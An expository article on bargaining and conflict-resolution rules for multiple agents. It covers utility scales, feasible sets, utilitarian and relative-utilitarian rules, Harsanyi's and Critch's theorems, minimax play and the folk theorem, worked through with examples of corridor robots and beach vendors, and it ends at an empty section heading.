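# Conflict-resolution rules for multiple agents: maximising joint utility, minimax and bargaining solutions

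## Conflicting plans and the payoffs agents can reach

A conflict-resolution rule determines one course of action for a group of agents who want different outcomes. The agents may be people, firms, states, robots or computer programs, as long as each has preferences and can act on them. A *joint plan* is a choice of action for every agent, and agents are in *conflict* when no joint plan is best for all of them. Economists study these rules in bargaining theory, and computer scientists took them up when programs that make their own plans began to interfere with one another. Several rules are in use, and they often lead to different joint plans in the same situation.

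Conflict in this sense differs from difficulty in coordinating. Two drivers who meet head-on and care only about avoiding a crash have the same goal, but they can still crash because "both swerve left" and "both swerve right" are equally good and each driver has to guess. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, makes this point about agents with one common payoff: a central planner can compute a best joint action, but agents that choose separately may pick parts of different ones. A convention or a short message solves that problem, whereas a conflict remains even after the agents have communicated.

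Two delivery robots, A and B, have routes through the same corridor, which is too narrow for them to pass each other. If they take turns, the payoffs are (40, 40), with A's written first. If A goes first all day, B spends the day waiting and the payoffs are (120, 0). If they agree on nothing, they block each other and the payoffs are (0, 0). A does so much better with a free corridor because every changeover breaks up its long runs. B has little to carry and finishes it all in its turns, so reserving the corridor for B would reduce A's payoff to 0 without raising B's, and that plan can be left out. The two robots are in conflict because A does best when it goes first all day and B does best when they take turns.

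Roboticists work on real versions of this problem. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) includes a test case in which robots share a corridor with no room to evade each other. They must decide when to enter and, if they meet, whether to retreat. In *GameChat* (2025), a robot heading for a hospital and another heading for a grocery store reach the same tight spot at the same time. They collide if both drive on and get stuck if neither does. Neither robot has information about how urgent the other's errand is, so the system has them exchange messages in ordinary language to settle which goes first.

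### What the numbers mean

The figures 40 and 120 are utilities. A utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. In bargaining theory, the utility of a lottery must also equal the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by their chances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows how to build such a function from three holidays. Someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. The function assigns 0 to Amsterdam and 1 to Cardiff. Bangkok's utility is the chance of Cardiff at which the person is indifferent between a guaranteed trip to Bangkok and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam. If that chance is three quarters, Bangkok has utility 3/4.

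The choice of 0 and 1 for the traveller's scale was arbitrary. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5 instead, Bangkok is 4, which is still three quarters of the way up. Both scales describe the same preferences, much as Fahrenheit and Celsius describe the same temperatures. In *The Bargaining Problem*, the paper that founded the field, Nash (1950) states the general rule that if u represents an agent's preferences, then so does au + b, for any positive number a and any number b.

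Rescaling a utility is harmless when one agent decides alone, but with two agents it can change which outcome looks best overall. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, describes a negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country over the tariff t, between 0 and 1, that the candidate will charge on the Union's goods. Let the Union's utility be 1 − t and the candidate's t. The two utilities then add up to 1 at every tariff. Doubling the Union's utility to 2(1 − t) alters nobody's preferences, but the sum becomes 2 − t, so a tariff of zero, which the Union prefers, now looks best overall.

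Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, distinguishes two ways of comparing agents' utilities. Adding utilities requires comparable *differences*, that is, a common unit, but not a common zero, because shifting one agent's zero adds the same constant to every total. Identifying the worst-off agent requires comparable *levels*. Harsanyi thinks people make such comparisons all the time, for instance when they give a spare concert ticket to the friend who would enjoy it most. He justifies them by arguing that differences in taste are caused by genes, education and experience, so the same psychological laws would yield anyone's utility from a full enough description of the person. He grants that nobody knows these laws well and that the estimates will often be wrong, especially across cultures, but a mistaken judgement can still be meaningful.

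The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy seems stricter than Harsanyi about comparisons between people. Preferences alone don't justify them, because two people might rank every outcome and every lottery identically even though Cardiff is a dream come true for one and only the best of a bad lot for the other. The two positions are compatible because Harsanyi also uses facts about people beyond their preferences, though it remains an open question how good those facts are.

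In practice there are easier ways to get a common unit. Nash points out that over a range where an agent's utility for money is roughly linear, the money equivalent of a good can serve as its utility. Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, likewise treats willingness to pay as a case where utilities have absolute meaning, although this measure counts a rich agent's wishes more heavily than a poor one's. An engineer who writes the utility functions of a whole fleet can choose a common unit. Adding the corridor payoffs, or calling A's 120 three times B's 40, makes sense if they are euros earned per day, but not if they are utilities with no common unit.

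### From joint plans to a feasible set

*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) turns a list of alternatives into a bargaining problem. Each alternative becomes a point with one coordinate per agent, equal to the utility that agent gets from it. One alternative is what happens if the agents reach no agreement, and its point is the *disagreement point*. For the corridor, this gives three points, with (0, 0) as the disagreement point.

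The agents can usually reach more than these points, because they can agree to let chance decide. In Kıbrıs's example, a couple who cannot choose between the park and the movies can toss a coin or choose according to Sunday's weather. A lottery's utility is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities, so a lottery between two points lies on the straight line between them. The *feasible set* consists of all combinations of payoffs the agents can reach together, including by lottery between joint plans. It is the convex hull of the original points, which is the region enclosed by a rubber band stretched around them. For the corridor, it is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (40, 40) and (120, 0).

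The upper edge of the triangle takes a line of algebra. Suppose the robots take turns with probability p and let A go first all day with probability 1 − p. Then A expects x = 40p + 120(1 − p) = 120 − 80p, and B expects y = 40p. Eliminating p gives

y = 60 − x/2, for x between 40 and 120.

A fair coin lands the robots halfway along, at (80, 20). Anywhere on this line, one more unit for B costs A two.

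These are exactly the *Pareto efficient* outcomes of the example. An outcome is Pareto efficient when no other feasible outcome is better for one agent and worse for none. The deadlock at (0, 0) is far from efficient, and (40, 20) is also inefficient because B could get 40 without A getting less. Efficiency only rules out waste, so (120, 0), where B gets nothing, is as efficient as (40, 40).

Peitler considers cases where agents are unable or not allowed to randomise, which can reduce the set of reachable payoffs to a few separate points. He also objects to rules that prescribe a coin toss for a single indivisible item. An arbitrator whose own preferences fit a utility function of the kind described above values the toss at the average of its two outcomes, and so cannot strictly prefer it to both of them. The lack of a lottery matters less to agents who meet often than to parties in a one-off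 dispute, because agents who meet often can average their payoffs over time. For example, robots that share a corridor every day can take turns on half the days and let A go first on the other half, which gives them long-run average payoffs of (80, 20).

When payoffs are measured in utilities, the shape of the feasible set also depends on each agent's attitude to risk. Kıbrıs varies the tariff case by giving the candidate country the utility √t. A certain tariff of one quarter is then worth 1/2 to the candidate, the same as an even chance between the full tariff and none. The candidate would therefore give up as much as half the expected tariff to avoid the gamble. This risk aversion makes the efficient edge of the feasible set bulge outwards instead of being a straight line.

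### What an agent can refuse, gain and concede

Kıbrıs points out that the disagreement point differs from every other outcome because any single agent can bring it about by refusing, whereas an agreement needs everyone's consent. Agents are therefore interested in outcomes that are *individually rational*, meaning that they give every agent at least what it gets without agreement. Every point of the corridor triangle is individually rational, though at (120, 0) B gets no more than it would by blocking the way.

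*PieArena* (2026), which ranks language models by how they negotiate, addresses such borderline cases. It first excludes any outcome that is a deal-breaker for some party. It then distinguishes outcomes that are at least as good as walking away for everyone from those that are strictly better, because an indifferent party may well prefer to leave, given the risk, the effort and the effect on its reputation. Under the strict version, B would reject (120, 0).

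An agent's *ideal payoff* (Kıbrıs calls it the aspiration payoff) is the most it could get while no other agent falls below its disagreement payoff. In the corridor, the ideal payoffs are 120 for A and 40 for B. The robots are in conflict because the pair (120, 40) lies well outside the triangle, so no joint plan can give both of them their ideal payoffs.

Three more quantities measure where the payoff an agent actually receives, x, falls between its disagreement payoff, d, and its ideal payoff, b.

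- Its *gain* is x − d.
- Its *concession* is b − x.
- Its *relative concession* is (b − x)/(b − d), the concession as a share of the agent's largest possible gain.

At the coin-toss outcome (80, 20), A gains 80 and concedes 40, which is a third of its largest possible gain. B gains 20 and concedes 20, which is half. So A concedes more in units, but B concedes more in proportion. Only the comparison of proportions stays the same under every change of scale. Moving an agent's zero changes neither its gain nor its concession. Changing its unit multiplies both by the same factor, which cancels out in the relative concession.

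All of these except the plain concession refer directly to the disagreement point, and even the concession depends on it through the ideal payoff. Suppose B's owner held an insurance policy that paid 10 on any day the robots deadlocked. The disagreement point would move to (0, 10), although the corridor had not changed. Letting A go first all day would no longer be individually rational, and A's ideal payoff would drop from 120 to 100, the most A can get while B still receives 10. Garrido-Merchán observes that for learning agents the disagreement point is the return each obtains if cooperation fails, and that designers have to specify it but usually leave it implicit. That seems a poor habit, given how much the rules depend on it.

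Kıbrıs notes that the construction treats two negotiations as the same problem if they share a feasible set and a disagreement point, even if they differ physically, and that critics have objected to this. A rule that uses only the triangle gives the same answer whether A carries medicines or souvenirs, and regardless of who used the corridor first. Anyone who thinks such facts should count has to include them in the utilities or use a different framework.

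### Who controls the agents

The same triangle can call for different rules, depending on who owns the robots and what the owners can promise each other.

If one company runs both robots, it can choose any point in the triangle without anyone's consent, and it can put both utilities on one scale. It also has no reason to let its own machines deadlock, so the disagreement point loses most of its relevance. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, calls this the planner perspective, in which someone outside the interaction tries to improve the welfare of everyone in it. He contrasts it with the individual perspective, in which an agent asks how to get what it wants from the others. Garrido-Merchán draws a similar line for groups of agents that divide a joint return. Whether some subgroup would do better on its own is useful diagnostic information when all the agents belong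 to one party, but it determines whether the arrangement is stable when they have independent owners.

Separate owners who can sign a binding contract are in the position Nash analysed. Each can refuse, so only individually rational outcomes are possible. Nash assumes that both bargainers are highly rational and equally skilled, that each knows the other's preferences fully, and that neither can affect the other without consent. These are strong idealisations, and the robots in *GameChat* already violate the assumption of full knowledge, since their priorities are private. Kıbrıs notes that a bargaining rule can be read either as a prediction of what such parties will agree on or as an arbitrator's advice. A rule that does well in one role might do badly in the other.

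Without binding contracts, agents may fail to reach outcomes in the feasible set. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs Baumann uses, two players who cooperate get 3 each and two who defect get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 4 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so two self-interested players who meet once and cannot commit themselves will both defect, even though (3, 3) is feasible and better for both than (1, 1). Baumann lists the inability to make credible commitments among the reasons why even intelligent agents end up in destructive conflicts. Repeated meetings help because the fear of retaliation can partly replace a contract. They may not be enough in the corridor, where A's owner can agree to alternate days, take Monday, and then break the agreement on Tuesday. *GameChat* raises the same difficulty for fixed right-of-way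 rules, which depend on agents following them even against their own interest.

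## Maximising the sum of utilities

Joint-utility maximisation is the simplest rule to state: choose the joint plan with the largest sum of the agents' utilities. Economists also call it the utilitarian rule. In the corridor, taking turns gives a total of 40 + 40 = 80, and letting A go first all day gives 120 + 0 = 120, so A gets the corridor. A concedes nothing, while B concedes 40, which is everything it could have had, and is no better off than in a deadlock. A's extra 80 outweighs B's loss of 40, and the rule ignores how the total is divided. A's owner could compensate B's out of the difference, but the rule does not require it.

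Adding utilities turns a conflict into a problem with one objective, which any planning method for a single agent can handle. It also makes lotteries unnecessary, because a lottery's expected total is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' totals and can never exceed the highest of them.

A planner who owns both robots can apply the rule to the whole feasible set, even if this leaves one robot with less than it could guarantee itself. Separate owners can refuse such an outcome, so *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* (Pivato, 2007) maximises the sum only among efficient outcomes that leave nobody below the disagreement point. This restriction doesn't change the outcome in the original corridor. In the version where B's owner has insurance that pays 10 for a deadlock, the chosen outcome changes from (120, 0) to (100, 10), which the robots can reach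 by letting A go first on three days out of four and taking turns on the fourth. B gains nothing from agreeing, because the insurer would also have paid 10. Under this rule, an agent with a better disagreement payoff is guaranteed at least that amount but isn't entitled to any share of the gains.

### The need for a common scale

Multiplying B's utilities by four changes the payoffs for taking turns to (40, 160), a total of 200. The total for letting A go first is still 120, so the rule switches to taking turns. Any factor above two has this effect.

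If the payoffs have no common unit, the rescaling changes nobody's preferences, as in the tariff example, and the rule's result is arbitrary. Pivato concludes that the sum is, strictly speaking, not well defined within the standard theory of utility. He adds that bargainers can easily manipulate it by rescaling the utilities they declare. B's owner would raise B's payoff from 0 to 40 by declaring the larger numbers, A's owner could respond by multiplying A's numbers too, and this could continue indefinitely. If the payoffs are euros per day, multiplying them by four is a false report that an auditor could detect. The rule therefore suits a company that runs its own fleet much better than it suits strangers.

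### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's 1955 theorem is the best-known argument for adding utilities rather than multiplying them or looking only at the smallest. The theorem is about anyone who ranks outcomes on behalf of a group, and it has three premises.

1. Each member's preferences over lotteries fit a utility function of the kind described earlier, in which a lottery is worth the average of its prizes.
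2. The group's ranking fits such a function as well.
3. If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, the group ranks them equally, and if every member prefers one of them, so does the group.

It follows that the group's utility is a constant plus a weighted sum of the members' utilities, with no negative weights.

The proof uses the third premise to show that the group's utility depends only on the members' payoffs, since two lotteries that each member values equally must have the same value for the group. By the other two premises, an even chance between two lotteries averages both the members' payoffs and the group's utility. A function that preserves averages for every mixture must be linear, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant. With a negative weight, the group would sometimes reject an option that all its members prefer.

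In the corridor example, suppose the group utility is 0 for deadlock, s for taking turns, and t for letting A go first all day. The weights then follow from 40w_A + 40w_B = s and 120w_A = t. If someone thinks the two plans are equally good, then s = t and w_B = 2w_A, so a unit of utility for B counts twice as much as a unit for A. Someone who weights the robots equally has to prefer letting A go first.

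The theorem does not determine the weights. Any argument for equal weights has to rest on comparisons between agents of the kind that Harsanyi defended and others doubt. Efficiency does not narrow the weights down either, because every efficient outcome of a convex feasible set maximises some weighted sum, as Critch shows in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017). The sum is largest at (120, 0) when w_B is below 2w_A, and at (40, 40) when w_B is above 2w_A. When w_B equals 2w_A, every point on the edge between them ties, including the coin toss at (80, 20), so no weights single out the coin toss. Critch lists this as a defect for negotiators who have a particular pair of payoffs in mind, and suggests altering the utilities slightly so that the edge becomes curved.

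Like Peitler's arbitrator, a group that meets the three premises cannot strictly prefer the coin toss to both of its outcomes. Many people do prefer the toss when two claims are equally good, because it gives both sides a chance. They have to reject the second premise, which is questionable because rules designed for one person's choices don't obviously apply to a group.

### Rescaling before adding

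Relative utilitarianism removes the dependence on scale by rescaling each agent's utility, so that the disagreement payoff becomes 0 and the ideal payoff becomes 1, before adding. If an agent's payoff is x, its disagreement payoff is d and its ideal payoff is b, the rule maximises the sum of (x − d)/(b − d) over all agents. Multiplying B's utilities by four now has no effect, because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of B's fraction by four.

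| Outcome | Payoffs | Plain sum | Sum with B's utilities times four | Relative sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first all day | (120, 0) | 120 | 120 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Coin toss | (80, 20) | 100 | 160 | 2/3 + 1/2 = 7/6 |
| Taking turns | (40, 40) | 80 | 200 | 1/3 + 1 = 4/3 |

The relative rule chooses taking turns. Each agent's fraction equals 1 minus its relative concession, so the rule minimises the sum of the relative concessions. That sum is 2/3 for taking turns, 5/6 for the coin toss and 1 for letting A go first. The rule does not spread the concessions evenly. When the agents take turns, A gives up 80 of a possible 120 and B gets its ideal payoff.

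Dividing by the ideal payoff can leave an agent worse off when a plan that would not be chosen anyway becomes better for that agent. Suppose the owners consider another plan, in which A has the corridor until noon, with payoffs (90, 25). Its relative sum is 90/120 + 25/40 = 1.375, slightly more than the 1.333 for taking turns, so the rule chooses it. If A's payoff from a full day in the corridor then rises from 120 to 140, the relative sum falls to 1.268 for the noon plan and 1.286 for taking turns. The rule now chooses taking turns, and A's payoff falls from 90 to 40.

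A's owner would therefore benefit from hiding how valuable a full day is. Rescaling prevents an owner from gaining by multiplying every number, but not from gaining by misreporting the value of one outcome. Pivato concedes that his analysis assumes true information about the bargainers' utilities, and that this assumption is false in practice.

Pivato's main argument for relative utilitarianism concerns a neutral arbitrator who ranks possible bargaining rules. The arbitrator prefers one rule to another if it is never worse for anyone and sometimes better. She applies the standard theory of lotteries consistently to random choices between rules, even when the odds vary from one dispute to another. She also regards all dictatorships as equally good, where a dictatorship gives one agent its ideal payoff and leaves the others at their disagreement payoffs. Pivato proves that relative utilitarianism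 is the only rule that no other rule beats under any ranking of this kind.

In the corridor example, the argument implies that taking turns is best if the two dictatorships are equally good. A's dictatorship gives (120, 0), and B's, the wasteful plan that reserves the corridor for B, gives (0, 40). If these are equally good, so is any lottery between them, including one that picks A's with probability 1/4 and gives (30, 30). Taking turns is better than that for both robots, so it is also better than either dictatorship. The coin toss at (80, 20) is an even chance of taking turns or A's dictatorship, so it ranks between the two.

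The argument depends mainly on the assumption of indifference between dictatorships. Pivato thinks this is reasonable for an arbitrator but does not expect it of the bargainers, since even people who favour equality tend to object slightly less to their own dictatorship than to someone else's. But if the payoffs are in euros, A's dictatorship produces 120 and B's only 40, and an arbitrator who knows this has a good reason to prefer A's. The assumption is therefore attractive mainly when the payoffs have no common unit.

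Peitler derives the same rule differently. He requires that a bargaining solution be interpretable as the most preferred alternative of someone who satisfies the standard axioms for individual choice. Such a person is never strictly better or worse off for randomising over actions. Together with other standard axioms, these two conditions single out relative utilitarianism. Like Harsanyi's second premise, the argument won't persuade anyone who thinks that a coin toss can be fairer than either of its outcomes.

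### Why a self-interested agent might accept the sum

B's owner has no selfish reason to accept (120, 0) in a single dispute, but that changes if the owners expect many disputes and don't know which side they will be on. Suppose each owner's robot is equally likely to be the one with the long runs on any given day. Both owners then do best under the plain sum, which always lets the robot with the long runs go first. It gives each of them an expected (120 + 0)/2 = 60 a day, compared with 50 from the coin toss and 40 from taking turns.

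This holds generally, because an agent with an equal chance of each role has an expected payoff equal to the sum of the payoffs divided by the number of roles, so whatever maximises the sum also maximises the expected payoff. Pivato applies this to a person who foresees a long series of bargaining problems in different roles, such as employer and worker, or landlord and tenant. Harsanyi had earlier asked people to imagine that they did not know their own circumstances. Pivato doubts that self-interested people would do this, and relies instead on their real ignorance about the future.

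Pivato still objects that the plain sum compares utilities between people. He proves that, among rules that ignore scale, relative utilitarianism gives each person the highest expected utility, provided that the size of the stakes is independent of the shape of the problem and that average stakes are the same in every role. He calls these conditions fairly restrictive, and the corridor example does not meet them, because the robot with the long runs always has three times as much at stake as the other. Relative utilitarianism would have the robots take turns, and each owner would lose 20 a day compared with the plain sum.

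The same reasoning applies to automated negotiation. When two programs negotiate over a finite list of possible deals, each has to choose how far to concede. Such a game can have several Nash equilibria, pairs of strategies where neither program gains by changing its own strategy alone, so self-interest in a single negotiation may not determine which deal they reach. If each program will play each side equally often, the averaging argument supports choosing the deal with the largest sum of utilities. That condition is plausible for software that a developer enters in many negotiations, sometimes as buyer and sometimes as seller.

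The argument that gains even out over time is less plausible for landlords and tenants, who seldom change places. Suppose that one owner's robot has the long runs on a fraction q of days. If the robots maximise the plain sum, that owner expects 120q a day and the other expects 120(1 − q), while taking turns would give each of them 40. Both prefer the sum as long as q lies between one third and two thirds, so the roles don't have to alternate exactly. At q = 0.8 the payoffs are 96 and 24, and the second owner would rather take turns. At q = 1 the second owner gets nothing, however long the arrangement lasts.

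Even with equal chances, an owner whose robot is in the weaker position on a given day would prefer a different rule for that day. Pivato says his scheme therefore needs irrevocable commitments in advance and a heavy penalty for breaking them.

### When the parties hold different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to the outcomes of a lottery. Critch drops that assumption and considers two parties who build a machine to act for both of them, such as a couple with a household robot or two nations with a shared AI system, but who disagree about what the machine will observe. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) presents the same result for any number of parties.

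In one example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green, and neither cares about the colour. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets a utility of 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second arrangement, which is in effect a bet on the colour.

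A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a sum with fixed weights cannot carry out the bet. Let Alice's share of the total weight be r. The robot gives Bob everything if r is below 1/3, cuts the cake in half if r is between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives Alice everything if r is above 2/3. The colour can affect the choice only if r is exactly 1/3 or 2/3, where the robot could use it to break the tie. Even then, either Alice or Bob has an expected utility of at most 20.

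What works is to multiply each party's weight by the probability that this party had assigned to what the robot observed. At each step the robot maximises

w₁ · P₁(observations) · E₁[U₁] + w₂ · P₂(observations) · E₂[U₂],

where P₁ and E₁ are the first party's own probabilities and expectations, and P₂ and E₂ the second's. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the weights become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Alice now has nine tenths of the total, which is above two thirds, so she gets the whole cake. Critch and Russell prove that a plan of action is Pareto efficient, by the parties' own expectations, exactly when it follows this formula for some starting weights. When the parties share their beliefs, the two probabilities are always equal and the weights never shift, which brings back Harsanyi's fixed sum.

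The fixed-weight sum is inefficient only when the robot reapplies it after each observation. Choosing the whole plan in advance to maximise a fixed-weight sum of the utility each party expects from it is still efficient. The shifting weights describe how the robot acts as it carries out that plan.

Smaller disagreements can also matter if evidence accumulates. Suppose Alice thinks red 60 per cent likely and Bob 40 per cent. If the robot looks once and sees red, Alice's share of the weight becomes 0.6, which is too little to change the division. This is right, because a bet on the colour would be worth only 0.6 × 30 = 18 to her, less than the 20 she gets from half the cake. If the robot instead sees two independent colour signals before it cuts the cake, two reds raise Alice's share of the weight to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69, and she gets the whole cake. Bob gets it all after two greens,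 and they get half each after a mixed result. Alice and Bob each expect 0.36 × 30 + 0.48 × 20 = 20.4, slightly more than the 20 from always sharing.

Alice and Bob both expect to gain from the bet, but it produces a total of 30 whatever the colour, while sharing produces 40. An outsider who wants to maximise the total utility they actually receive would stop them from betting, even though both want to. Efficiency here therefore depends on accepting each party's beliefs, and a planner who thinks one of them is mistaken has a reason not to accept them.

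Critch assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and have finished learning from them. If Alice suspects that Bob has seen evidence she lacks, she may prefer to give up some of her weight in exchange for his information. Once a red cake appears, Bob has lost the bet and expects nothing, and Critch and Russell note that the arrangement relies on the parties' willingness to uphold the contract after that point.

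Like Harsanyi's theorem, Critch's result does not determine the starting weights. A machine that serves Alice alone and ignores Bob is Pareto efficient, though Bob would never agree to build it. Critch points out that his result does not account for what each party would get without a deal, and that negotiators would have an incentive to exaggerate that payoff to get more weight.

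## Minimax play: securing the best worst case

Neither owner in the corridor can bring about a joint plan alone, because the other can refuse. Each can, however, choose a strategy for its own robot without asking anyone. *Minimax play* means choosing the strategy whose worst case is best. The agent works out, for each of its strategies, the lowest payoff the others could leave it with, and picks the strategy for which this lowest payoff is highest. That payoff is its *security level*, the amount it can guarantee itself whatever the others do:

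v_i = max over s_i of ( min over s_−i of u_i(s_i, s_−i) ),

where s_i is agent i's own strategy and s_−i stands for the strategies of everyone else.

"Minimax" and "maximin" can also refer to two rules for choosing a joint plan. The egalitarian rule maximises the smallest gain across the agents, and the rule of minimax relative concession minimises the largest relative concession. Both rules compare one agent with another. Minimax play compares only one agent's payoffs under different actions by the others, so it needs no common scale of utility. Multiplying B's utilities by four, for example, does not change how any agent plays.

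Terms vary even for a single agent's strategies. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, call the self-protecting strategy maximin and reserve minimax for a strategy that holds the *opponent's* best payoff as low as possible. Here, "punishment" refers to that second strategy.

### The minimax theorem

The case for minimax play is clearest in two-player zero-sum games, where whatever one player wins the other loses. Suppose player 1 picks a row of this table while player 2 picks a column. Player 2 then pays player 1 the amount in the cell.

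| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | 0 |
| Bottom | 1 | 2 |

The worst case is 0 for Top and 1 for Bottom, so without randomising player 1 can guarantee only 1. If it plays Top with probability p, it expects 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p against Left and 2(1 − p) = 2 − 2p against Right. The smaller of these is largest where they are equal, at p = 1/4, which guarantees an average of 1.5. Player 2 can keep player 1's average from exceeding this by choosing each column half the time, since both rows then give player 1 an average of 1.5.

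Von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two figures coincide in every finite two-player zero-sum game. If A is the table of payments, and y and x are the probabilities with which the players choose rows and columns, then

max over y of min over x of yᵀAx = min over x of max over y of yᵀAx.

The common number is the *value* of the game. Randomising is essential to the result. Without it, player 1 could guarantee only 1 in the example, while player 2 could ensure only that player 1 gets no more than 2.

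Linear programming finds the strategies by maximising or minimising a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities. Player 1's program maximises u subject to 1 + 2p ≥ u and 2 − 2p ≥ u, with p between 0 and 1. If player 2 plays Left with probability q, its program minimises v subject to 3q ≤ v and 2 − q ≤ v. Larger games need one inequality for each action of the opponent. As von Stengel (2022) explains in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, the two programs form a dual pair. By the duality theorem, their optimal values are equal, which proves von Neumann's result. In October 1947, George Dantzig described his new ideas on linear programming to von Neumann, who answered with a lecture on duality and conjectured that the duality theorem was equivalent to the minimax theorem. Dantzig's 1951 proof of duality from the minimax theorem turned out to need an extra assumption, and von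 Stengel gives a proof without it.

The theorem is also useful when the players' interests are not opposed. To find an agent's security level in a two-player game, one can replace the other player with an adversary who cares only about lowering the agent's payoff. This makes the game zero-sum, so the highest payoff the agent can guarantee itself equals the lowest payoff to which the adversary can hold it. In two-player zero-sum games, Garrido-Merchán notes, the pairs of minimax strategies are the Nash equilibria, and all of them have the same payoffs. In other games, a pair of minimax strategies need not be a Nash equilibrium, and different equilibria can have different payoffs.

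### Two vendors

*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) describes two hot-dog vendors in a beach town. Every day each vendor takes a cart either to the airport, where there are 80 customers, or to the beach, where there are 200. Vendor 1 makes $3 per customer and vendor 2 makes $1. If they go to the same place, they split the customers equally. The payoffs, with vendor 1's first, are as follows.

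| | Vendor 2 at the airport | Vendor 2 at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor 1 at the airport | (120, 40) | (240, 200) |
| Vendor 1 at the beach | (600, 80) | (300, 100) |

Vendor 1 makes at least 120 at the airport and at least 300 at the beach. The beach is better for vendor 1 wherever vendor 2 goes, so randomising doesn't help and vendor 1's security level is 300. Vendor 2 makes at least 40 at the airport and at least 100 at the beach. The beach is also better for vendor 2 wherever vendor 1 goes, so vendor 2's security level is 100.

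Minimax play and joint-utility maximisation both go wrong here, in different ways.

| Rule | Locations | Payoffs | Total | Difference from security levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax play by both | Both at the beach | (300, 100) | 400 | 0 and 0 |
| Maximising the sum | Vendor 1 at the beach, vendor 2 at the airport | (600, 80) | 680 | +300 and −20 |

If both vendors play minimax, they crowd the beach, nobody serves the airport, and they make 400 together instead of a possible 680. The plan that makes 680 gives vendor 2 only 80, which is 20 less than it can guarantee itself. Vendor 2 will refuse that plan unless vendor 1 compensates it with a side payment, which would determine how they split the 680.

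They could improve on 400 even without payments by serving both places and taking turns at the beach. If vendor 1 has the beach on a fraction f of days, it averages 240 + 360f and vendor 2 averages 200 − 120f. Both do better than (300, 100) whenever f lies between one sixth and five sixths.

The waste occurs because the vendors have no way to hold each other to an agreement, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Pessimism is not the cause, since a vendor who knew exactly where the other was going would still choose the beach.

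### Security levels in agreements

An agent that intends to cooperate can still use its security level to judge offers. Munoz de Cote and Littman, in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games*, take the pair of security levels as the disagreement point, because no rational player would agree to less. For the vendors that point is (300, 100), which is also what they would get if each did what was best for itself.

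A player's security level can differ from what it would get without an agreement. A player in a Nash equilibrium gets at least its security level, because otherwise it would switch to its minimax strategy, but it may get much more. If the players would fall back on such an equilibrium when talks fail, security levels understate their payoffs without an agreement. Security levels are a safe choice of disagreement point when nobody can predict what would happen if talks failed.

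Security levels also limit what agents can enforce when they meet repeatedly. Suppose the vendors agree to swap places every day, and that after any breach both go to the beach for good. On its airport day, vendor 1 would make 240 at the airport and 300 at the beach. Let γ be the discount factor, the weight a vendor gives to a dollar tomorrow relative to a dollar today. Keeping the agreement is worth (240 + 600γ)/(1 − γ²) to vendor 1, and breaking it is worth 300/(1 − γ). Keeping it is at least as good when γ is 0.2 or more. Vendor 2's corresponding payoffs are 80, 200 and 100, which give the same threshold, so even fairly impatient vendors would keep the agreement.

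Vendor 1 could not use this kind of threat to make vendor 2 go to the airport every day. Vendor 2 would earn 80 there, but it can earn 100 even if vendor 1 does its worst by occupying the beach permanently.

The general result is the *folk theorem*. Under mild conditions, if the players are patient enough, the repeated game has an equilibrium for any feasible combination of payoffs that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others can force on it. *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007) describes the construction, in which the players follow a schedule that produces the agreed average payoffs, and if one of them deviates, all the others switch to punishing it. The theorem rules out very little, so the players still need another rule to choose among the many agreements they could enforce.

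The patience players need depends on how they punish defection. Garrido-Merchán calculates this for a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays each player 3, mutual defection pays each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. If players answer a single defection by defecting forever, cooperation is stable when γ is at least 1/2. If they only copy the other's last move (tit-for-tat), γ must be at least 2/3, because the punishment is milder.

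The computations are manageable for two players. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2005) uses the folk theorem to find equilibria efficiently when the payoffs are given as a table, and Munoz de Cote and Littman extended the method to games with many steps, such as robots moving on a grid. Their algorithm first solves two zero-sum games, which yield a defensive strategy and a punishment for each player. It then looks for a joint plan that gives both players more than their security levels, and adds the punishments as threats. If there is no such plan, both players use their defensive strategies. Andersen and Conitzer point out that in very large games, even finding the minimax strategies can require too much computation.

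Borgs and colleagues prove that in three-player games, even approximating the lowest payoff to which two players can hold the third is NP-hard, so an efficient general method probably doesn't exist. The two players have to randomise independently, and finding the best way to do so can be as hard as deciding whether three colours are enough to colour a network so that no two neighbours match. The third player can still compute its own security level by treating the other two as a single adversary, but this may be lower than any payoff they could force on it without a shared source of randomness.

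### When to prepare for the worst

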